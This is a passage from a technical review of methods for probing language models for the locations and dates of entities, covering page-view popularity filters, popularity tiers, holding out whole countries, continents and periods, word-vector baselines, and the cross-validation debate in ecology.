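Replacing page views with another popularity proxy isn't a simple fix. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) compared several proxies for rivers, natural disasters and car models, and concluded that they aren't interchangeable. For rivers, page views, incoming links and the number of edits on English Wikipedia all correlated with one another above 0.7. For car models, page views correlated most strongly with edits (0.73), and for disasters the strongest correlation was between page views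 and incoming links (0.68).

### Languages, news and the calendar

Some errors in page views are random, but others consistently favour certain kinds of entity.

The choice of language edition is one source of bias. Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese page views correlate at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models, but at only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake in Sichuan may be well known to Chinese readers but hardly known to English ones. If a model was trained on a lot of Chinese text, filtering by English page views would remove entities that appear often in its training data. Adding up views from several editions would help, ideally weighted by each language's share of the training text.

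News also produces large bursts of views. When Braslavski and colleagues ranked natural disasters by their 2024 page views, Hurricane Beryl, which struck that summer, was in the top group with the AD 79 eruption of Vesuvius. Using several years of views reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose one article gets 100 views a month for 35 months and 50,000 in a single month after a news story, while another gets a steady 1,500 a month. Their three-year totals are nearly equal, at 53,500 and 54,000, but their monthly medians are 100 and 1,500, so a filter based on the median would separate them.

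Page views also favour recent subjects, because they reflect what interests people now, while training text includes books, newspapers and websites from many decades. The Xiaomi SU7, an electric car that went on sale in 2024, is in the same top group as the Honda CR-V, which Honda has sold since the 1990s. In a historical dataset, a minister from the 1950s may get few page views today but appear often in digitised newspapers.

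Views from after a model's training can also overstate what it has read, as they do for the Xiaomi and the hurricane. A model whose training text ends in 2023 can't have read about Beryl, however many people looked it up a year later. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views at OLMo's cutoff for this reason, and give Greenland as an example of a subject that became more popular afterwards. Gurnee and Tegmark used views from 2018 to 2020, before Llama-2's training text ends, so their filter avoids this problem. Abdallah and colleagues used one set of views, running to the end of 2024, for all 22 models, including Llama-2.

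### Better scores from fewer entities

Removing obscure entities makes a dataset cleaner but also raises the scores. Barenholtz scored the same representations on two sets of test rows, so his results can show this effect. The larger set has every place or historical figure whose name contains a word in GloVe. The smaller set has only those that also have an entity vector, which he used as a comparison and which is a fixed vector for a single Wikipedia article.

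| Label | Representation | R², larger set | R², with entity vector |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Latitude | GloVe | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Latitude | Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Latitude | Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Longitude | GloVe | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Longitude | Pythia 2.8B | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Longitude | Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Year of death | GloVe | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Year of death | Pythia 2.8B | 0.70 | 0.74 |
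| Year of death | Llama-2 7B | 0.78 | 0.82 |

All nine scores rise, though the models are the same. The gain is small for places because only 706 of the 6,690 are removed. It is larger for people, where 2,609 of 7,316 are removed.

The excluded places must have scored much worse than the rest to move the average at all. If their coordinates are about as spread out as the others', Llama-2's R² is roughly between 0.7 and 0.8 for them and about 0.9 for the rest. This estimate is rough because the scores are rounded and Barenholtz refitted the probes on the smaller set. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the excluded historical figures and 0.82 for the rest.

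GloVe's scores rise too, and by just as much for year of death. So at least some of the gain probably comes from the rows themselves, for example from clearer clues in the remaining names, rather than from how much Llama-2 has read about the entities.

This coverage filter depends on whether an entity has a vector, not on its page views. A place can lack a vector just because its name in the dataset differs from the article's title. All the places had already passed the 5,000-view cutoff, which shows that a single cutoff leaves entities that vary widely in difficulty in the dataset.

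The released file lists each place's page views, so a researcher could easily measure their effect by raising the cutoff in steps and reporting the score and the number of remaining places at each step. Until someone does, a score on places with over a million views is hard to compare with a score on places with over 5,000, even for the same model.

### Head, torso and tail

A builder can keep entities at every level of popularity and score each level separately, instead of choosing one cutoff. Braslavski and colleagues built RiDiC this way, with 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They used it to check the facts in longer texts that language models write about each entity.

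They started from every item of the right type in Wikidata and kept those with an English Wikipedia article, which reduced 426,449 rivers to 40,914. They ranked the remaining items by page views in 2024 and divided the ranking into three tiers, called head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total views. For example, if six rivers had 600, 400, 200, 200, 200 and 200 views, each tier would have 600 views. The first river would be the head, the next two the torso, and the last three the tail.

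A small number of articles get a large share of page views. For example, 81 rivers, including the Yangtze and the Jordan, account for a third of all views of river articles.

Finally, they sampled from each tier, aiming for 100 entities from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail, spread as evenly as possible over four regions of the world. Rivers and disasters had fewer than 100 head entities, so they took all of them and made up the difference from the tail. They also left out very short articles, which had too little text to check the facts against. Excluding these articles made the sampled entities slightly more popular.

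These are the shares of facts about rivers that their automatic checker found support for in the English Wikipedia article:

| Tier | Rivers | Llama-3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Head | 81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Torso | 200 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Tail | 719 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

Llama's overall score of 0.31 depends mostly on how many tail rivers are in the sample. With equal numbers from each tier it would be 0.42, and with head rivers alone it would be 0.58. The gap between the models is wider in the tail (0.25) than in the head (0.16).

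The same pattern appears when the answer is a number, as it is for a probe. Braslavski and colleagues extracted river lengths from the texts and compared them with Wikidata. Llama's typical error was 84 km for head rivers and 223 km for tail rivers, even though the popular rivers are generally longer. For GPT-5, the errors were 51 and 99 km.

Tail rivers may score lower for reasons besides having less text written about them. They are more likely to share a name with another river, and English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. If a model writes about the wrong one, its facts will be wrong for the river in the dataset. Tail rivers also have shorter articles, which support fewer of the facts that a model gets right.

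### Two probes with the same average

Invented numbers show what tiers could add to a probing study. Suppose a test set has 10% of its places in the head, 20% in the torso and 70% in the tail, with coordinates equally spread out in each, and researchers probe two models:

| Tier | Share of places | R², model A | R², model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Head | 10% | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Torso | 20% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
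| Tail | 70% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Models A and B have the same overall score, but Model A's activations contain accurate locations for well-known places and much less about obscure ones, as one would expect if it learned the locations from text. The probe on Model B does about equally well on both, which it might achieve from spelling, since spelling can give the same clues for obscure towns as for famous ones.

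A cutoff that removed the tail would also hide the difference. Model A would then score 0.92 and model B 0.71, and a reader might conclude that A is simply better, without learning that it does worse on 70% of the original places.

A steep decline like model A's doesn't prove that the model learned locations, because well-known places may also have more informative names. The improvement in GloVe's scores is a reason to suspect this. Scoring GloVe or a spelling predictor on the same tiers would show how much of the decline comes from the names.

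Real models can also respond to popularity in different ways. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked three models to list everything they knew about 600 entities, 200 from each of three popularity tiers. The tiers were entities with under 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more statements in Wikidata. From the lowest tier to the highest, the share of known facts that GPT-5.4 mentioned rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while the share of its own statements that the sources supported fell from 0.69 to 0.62. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose. Llama 4 Scout mentioned about 9% of the known facts in every tier.

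### Choosing tiers for a probing dataset

RiDiC's tiers would need changes for a probe. A head of 81 rivers is enough when a model writes roughly 30 checkable facts about each, but a probe makes only one prediction per place. A test set with a fifth of the rows would include only about 16 of these rivers, far too few for a reliable R². Fixed boundaries, such as 50,000 and 500,000 views, would probably give more useful group sizes, and the builder can adjust them before running any model.

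If 70% of the probe's training rows come from the tail, the choice of λ will mostly suit places that the model has read little about. Training on equal numbers from each tier avoids this but uses fewer rows. Fitting a probe on only the well-known places and testing it on all three tiers would show whether obscure training rows make the probe worse.

R² depends on how spread out the places are, so it can mislead when the tiers cover different parts of the world. Reporting the median error in kilometres next to R² for each tier makes the problem visible.

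A single page-view cutoff is still reasonable when a study needs only a rough list of entities that are likely to appear in a model's training data. It takes less work than dividing the entities into tiers, and it avoids small groups with noisy scores. Even then, the builder should release the page views, the language edition and the dates they cover, so that others can create tiers later.

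## Holding out whole countries and periods

Splitting by complex or by creator keeps closely related entries from appearing in both training and test sets, but towns in the same country can also help a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark's main split of the world dataset does not group places by country, so when a French town is in the test set, other French towns are in training with their coordinates. A probe may then be able to place the town fairly well from its country alone. Researchers have tested for this by removing whole countries, continents and periods from training, and by measuring how well simple word associations predict location and date.

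### Adding up countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the problem themselves. Suppose the activation for any French town contains a component that means "is in France", the activation for any German town contains one that means "is in Germany", and so on. A probe for latitude can then learn one weight per country:

latitude = 46.5 × [in France] + 51 × [in Germany] + 40 × [in Spain] + …

Each bracket is 1 if the town is in that country and 0 otherwise. The weights are the average latitudes of the training places in each country, so the probe predicts the same latitude for every town in a country. For France it predicts 46.5 degrees north, which is close for Lyon, at 45.8, but about four degrees off for Lille, at 50.6. Most countries are small compared with the world, so this probe would have a high R², even though it would have learned where France is from the labels and the model had no information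 about it.

Removing all French places from training shows whether a probe relies on country membership to predict location. The "in France" component never appears in the training rows, so ridge regression gives it zero weight, and a probe that relies on such components predicts roughly the world average for a French town. If the activations instead contain a direction for latitude itself, the weights learned from other countries should also work for France.

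### Removing one block at a time

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each without one country, state, borough, century, decade or year, and tested each probe on the missing block. These are the average proximity errors for the largest Llama-2 model in 2023, where 0.5 is chance:

| Dataset | Block | Ordinary split | Block held out |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
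| USA | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When a country is held out, the error more than doubles but stays far below chance, so separate components for each country can't fully explain the results. Model size made little difference here, since the smallest Llama-2 model had a held-out error of 0.170.

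New York has five boroughs, so removing one leaves a large part of the map without training examples. For historical figures, removing a century made almost no difference. Most centuries have training examples before and after them, and the probe's typical error is already about a century.

In plots of the held-out countries and states, the probe usually put a country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

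They find some support for this when they compress the activations to a few components before fitting the probe. As they add components, the rank correlation rises much faster than R². They think a few components are enough to put places in order, and the probe needs the rest to convert that order into degrees.

The holdout rules out only the simplest version of the country explanation. As they acknowledge, a model could have a hierarchy of components that don't follow national borders, such as "western Europe", "French-speaking" and "uses the euro". A probe trained without France would learn weights for these from Belgium, Germany and Spain. It would then put French towns somewhere among those countries, in the right part of the world but the wrong place, much like the errors in the plots.

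They guess that models use something between a list of countries and a smooth map. They suggest that a model may represent each place as a mixture of nearby reference points, at several levels of detail, and that larger models have more of these points. They also propose examining saved versions of a model from different stages of training to see whether country components gradually form a map. The holdouts don't test either idea.

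### Leaving out a type of entity

Types of entity could cause a similar problem. A probe might add up one direction for the latitudes of cities and an unrelated one for the latitudes of lakes, in which case the model would have no common representation of latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore removed one type at a time from the probe's training data. They did not remove types that make up most of a dataset, such as songs among the artworks, because that would have left too little to train on.

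For the largest model, the average proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for the world, from 0.173 to 0.203 for the United States, and from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York. It stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. These results suggest that different types largely share the same directions.

Headlines did worse, with error rising from 0.144 to 0.219, and artworks did worst, rising from 0.159 to 0.271. But the rank correlation for artworks stayed high, so the probe still put works of the held-out type in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect a constant shift, because books, films and songs are spread differently over the decades. If a probe trained without books dated all of them ten years too late, their order would be perfect, but many other works would lie between each prediction and the true date.

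### Word vectors for cities and countries

A model's information about which country a town is in could come from word co-occurrence, which is much simpler than a map. French towns, for example, tend to appear in text near the same words, such as "commune", "Paris" and "euro". Static word vectors record only which words occur together, so they make a useful comparison.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, made this comparison before the six datasets existed. They collected 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people and trained probes on a random 80% of them. They compared Word2Vec, a set of static vectors, with three families of language models from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the average errors on the remaining cities.

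| Representation | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 2,612 km |
| BERT, large | 3,077 km | 3,315 km |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 km | 3,876 km |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 4,613 km |

Probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 km, so all four representations contain some geographic information. But only the large BERT model beat Word2Vec, and only with the linear probe. Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as "relatively accurate continent-wise, but not precise".

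They also predicted the centres of 249 countries and territories from their names. This test is closer to a holdout, because each country has only one row and the probe can't have learned its position from other places inside it. With the small neural network, the error was 3,738 km for Word2Vec and 3,603 km for the large BERT model, compared with about 8,600 km for shuffled labels. So even static vectors contain some information about where countries are relative to one another, although having neighbouring countries in the training set probably helps the probe.

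Gurnee and Tegmark object that the language models in that study were very small compared with Llama-2. They did not test static vectors on their own datasets, so it remained unclear how much word associations could explain their result.

### Static vectors on the released datasets

Barenholtz ran that test in a March 2026 study, revised later that year. He represented each name by the average of its word vectors, so "Caspian Sea" became the average of "Caspian" and "Sea", and fitted ridge probes with the original split. Probes on three sets of static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, with no network processing the names.

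The Llama-2 probes do considerably better, mostly because of how the network processes the name. They can also draw on every token of a name, including fragments that have no word vector, but this accounts for less of the gain. Averaging Llama-2's own input vectors over all the tokens gave only 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death.

Part of that work is to identify which entity the name refers to. An average of word vectors is the same for Paris in France and Paris in Texas if both appear simply as "Paris". Barenholtz's entity vectors avoid this problem because each one belongs to a single Wikipedia article. A system called Wikipedia2Vec learns each vector from the words around links to its article and from the articles linked with that article. The next table covers only entities with such a vector, and these entities are easier for every method.

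| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
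| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2, with a difference in R² that is within the margin of error. For places, they match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia must get some entities badly wrong even though it places most of them more precisely.

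Barenholtz points out that the comparison favours the entity vectors in two ways. They come with the correct entity already identified, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets. He therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can support scores this high, not as a fair competitor to a language model. Averaged word vectors, by contrast, probably understate what word associations can do, because they ignore word order and give each word a single meaning.

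The largest language model he tested was the smallest Llama-2. Larger models may contain finer information, and newer ones remain untested with these baselines.

### A predictor that receives only the country or century

Barenholtz's predictor, given only each place's true country, has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe. A similar predictor, given only the century of each person's death, has an R² of 1.00.

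The next table gives the correlations that remain after he subtracts each group's average. These correlations show how well the probes order entities within a group.

| Representation | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

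Barenholtz concludes from these results that the language models' advantage is mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. A model could do this using richer word associations, without a map or a timeline.

For years of death, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the century alone accounts for almost all the variance. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, compared with about 450 years for the whole dataset, so the variance within centuries is 29²/450², or 0.4% of the total. Any sizeable gain in R² has to come from differences between centuries, whatever kind of information the model has.

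The weak ordering within centuries is also what an imprecise timeline would produce. Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.78 and makes errors of the same typical size throughout the dataset. If it is well calibrated, its predictions rise by 0.78 years for each year of the true date, with a random scatter of √(0.78 × 0.22) × 450, or about 186 years. Within a century, the true dates contribute only 0.78 × 29, or about 23 years, of variation. The expected correlation is

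r = 23 / √(23² + 186²) = 0.12

This is exactly Llama-2's result. The same calculation gives 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe, also very close to the observed values. The correlations within centuries therefore can't show whether a model sorts people into centuries or has a blurred timeline.

The case is stronger for places. About 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so an evenly blurred map with Llama-2's R² of 0.88 would have a within-country correlation of about 0.48, but the observed correlation is 0.35. For longitude, the expected correlation is about 0.42 and the observed one is 0.23. Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all differences within countries. This raised Llama-2's R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences that the probe predicts within countries make it less accurate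 overall.

Another of his tests suggests that the activations contain more local information than the ordinary probe recovers. He removed from the activations everything that a linear predictor could derive from the country label. A new probe then had an R² of almost zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These are much higher than the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23. The original probe probably misses small differences because errors between countries dominate its training.

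When he also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some information about positions within countries that these vectors don't account for. That information could still be coarse, such as which province a town is in.

### Removing whole continents and long periods

Barenholtz then held out much larger blocks, one of his five continents or five periods at a time. For each label, he combined the predictions for all five held-out blocks and computed a single pooled R².

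| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2 with a random split | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

For held-out continents, all five representations give worse predictions than always guessing the average of all the places. For held-out periods, only the two language models do better than guessing the average, and only slightly.

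Zero is a demanding standard here, because the average includes the missing block and the probe has never had access to it. A probe that learned nothing could only guess the average of the other four blocks. With five equal blocks, that guess is 5/4 times as far from the missing block's centre as the overall average is, so the squared distance is 1.56 times as large. If 80% of the variance lies between blocks, the guess has an R² of

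1 − (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.56) = −0.45

By this standard, all five representations contain some information that carries over to a missing period, including GloVe at −0.11.

For continents, the same calculation, using rough estimates of their centres and their actual numbers of places, gives about −0.35 for latitude and −0.65 for longitude. Llama-2's probe scores a little better than that for latitude and about the same for longitude. By this measure, training the probe on four continents hardly helps it predict longitudes in the fifth.

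The errors for individual blocks show where the failure is worst. These are Llama-2's median errors:

| Missing continent | Latitude | Longitude | Missing period | Year of death |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Africa | 19.5° | 16.9° | 935 BC to AD 1150 | 509 years |
| Americas | 26.6° | 152.5° | 1151 to 1385 | 133 years |
| Asia | 6.5° | 70.3° | 1386 to 1599 | 108 years |
| Europe | 34.4° | 23.6° | 1600 to 1814 | 97 years |
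| Oceania | 54.4° | 147.8° | 1815 to 2021 | 337 years |

Longitude errors are largest for the Americas and Oceania, which lie at opposite ends of the scale. To predict them correctly, the probe would have to go beyond the longitudes it was trained on. Similarly, the probe does much worse on the earliest and latest historical periods, which have training examples on only one side. The three middle periods have errors of about 100 to 130 years, similar to the 101 years for the whole dataset with a random split.

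A linear probe can fail outside the range it was fitted on even if the model has a good map. For example, the activations might represent longitude as a curve that looks nearly straight across Europe, Africa and Asia but bends further on. A straight line fitted to those three continents would then give the wrong longitudes for the Americas. The continent holdout therefore shows that the probe does not extend to new continents, but not that the model has no map.

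### Why the two kinds of holdout look so different

Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes did clearly better than chance on held-out countries, while Barenholtz found almost complete failure on held-out continents. The results are compatible, partly because the measures score the same mistake differently.

Suppose a probe trained without France places every French town 700 km too far north-east. If 5% of the other places have predictions within 700 km of a town's true location, that town's proximity error is 0.05, which looks good. But if French towns have a standard deviation of 300 km in that direction, R² for France alone is 1 − 700²/300², or −4.4, which looks very bad. If the probe misplaced every country by 700 km when that country was left out of training, and places worldwide had a standard deviation of 5,000 km, R² pooled across all countries would be 0.98.

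The R² for a single held-out country is almost useless because it compares the error with the size of the country. Barenholtz pools the continents for this reason. Proximity error depends on how many other predictions are nearby, so it can look good when the held-out country is in an empty part of the map.

The size of the blocks probably matters more than the choice of measure. Holding out France still leaves Belgium, Spain and Germany in training, while holding out a continent leaves few neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark's own result for New York supports this explanation. The boroughs, like the continents, divide the map into five large pieces, and the proximity error for held-out boroughs was close to chance.

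The two studies also average differently. The proximity errors are averages over blocks, so a small country may count as much as a large one. Pooled R² gives every place equal weight, and large errors in the Americas and Oceania can dominate it. Neither study reports both measures for the same blocks, so the effect of each difference is unknown. Such results would be easier to compare if studies reported the median error in kilometres for each held-out country, next to the error of a probe that always guesses the training average.

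### The dispute in ecology

Ecologists have argued over the same choice of splits for years. They measure something, such as the amount of wood in a forest, at a limited number of sites and use climate and satellite data to predict it everywhere else. Nearby sites tend to be similar, and a random split often tests a model on sites close to those it was trained on. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forests in central Africa in which R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how the researchers evaluated the predictions.

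*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) argues for holding out whole blocks of data. In one example, a model predicted where 43 female elk in Canada would spend their time. Its performance looked outstanding when each animal's recorded positions were split between the training and test sets, but was notably lower and varied much more when all of an animal's positions were kept in the same set.

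They also simulated species on 100 artificial landscapes, which let them check the true error on new ones. Random splits underestimated the error, while splits by block gave estimates much closer to the true value. The blocks had to be considerably larger than the distance over which errors resembled one another.

Roberts and colleagues consider random splits fair when a model will only make predictions for the same places, periods or groups it was trained on. They recommend holding out blocks when the model will make predictions for new ones, or when the goal is to find out which variables really matter. They also warn that a large block may remove a whole range of conditions from training, such as all the cold sites. The test then requires extrapolation and can make the model look worse than it is. Removing the Americas has a similar effect on a longitude probe.

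Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue against using spatial blocks to judge a finished map in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon as the truth, so they could compute the real error of any prediction. They drew 500 samples of 500 sites each in three ways, trained a model on each sample, and compared several estimates of the model's error with the real error.

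Random splits gave nearly correct estimates of map accuracy when the sites were spread over the whole area. They overestimated accuracy when the sites were clustered, because the test sites were then closer to training sites than most of the map was. The two spatial methods underestimated accuracy in every case. Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing a map on a new random sample of the whole area, which gives an unbiased estimate even if some test sites are close to training sites.

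Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the Amazon experiment, and they see some truth in both positions. They propose splits in which test sites are about as far from training sites as the places where the model will be used. These splits gave reliable estimates of accuracy for both spread-out and clustered sites, but even they overestimated accuracy when the model had to predict an entirely new region.

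### A new town or a new region

The argument of Wadoux and colleagues supports using the random split to estimate how well the probe would place another entity from the same list. The estimate is fair because the test set is a random sample of that list. It would not be fair for all the world's villages, because a list of places with popular English Wikipedia articles is not a random sample of villages.

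Researchers who probe language models usually want to know what the model's activations contain, and they can't learn this from an estimate of map accuracy. They don't need a map of the world's towns because they already have the coordinates. The main objection to spatial blocks therefore matters little here, although the warning about extrapolation still applies.

| What the researcher removes from training | What a good score shows |
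|---|---|
| Random entities | The probe can place a new entity from a familiar country or period, possibly by using its siblings |
| Whole complexes or creators | The probe can do this without siblings |
| A country or century with neighbours on both sides | The probe can fill a gap between familiar regions or periods |
| A continent, or the earliest or latest period | The probe can extend its coordinates beyond the training range |

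A method that does well on one kind of test can do worse on another. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained recent language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. Some models received the coordinates as text, and others received them as vectors designed to be similar for nearby locations.

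The models with text coordinates were best at reproducing descriptions of training locations, where an exact coordinate works like an ID number. In regions missing from training, the models with the vectors did better. Testing only the training locations would have favored the wrong method for new regions. This experiment trains models to use coordinates, so it can't show whether an ordinary language model has a map, but it shows why researchers need to test recall of training locations and generalization to new regions separately.

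Even when a probe succeeds on held-out countries, word associations may still explain the result, since neighbouring countries share much of their vocabulary. Barenholtz therefore also suggests tests in which an entity's location conflicts with its name and usual associations. One *GPSBench* question of this kind gives the name San Diego and a latitude of about 10.3 degrees north, and asks for the longitude. The latitude rules out San Diego, California, so a model that relies on the name's strongest association will give the wrong longitude.
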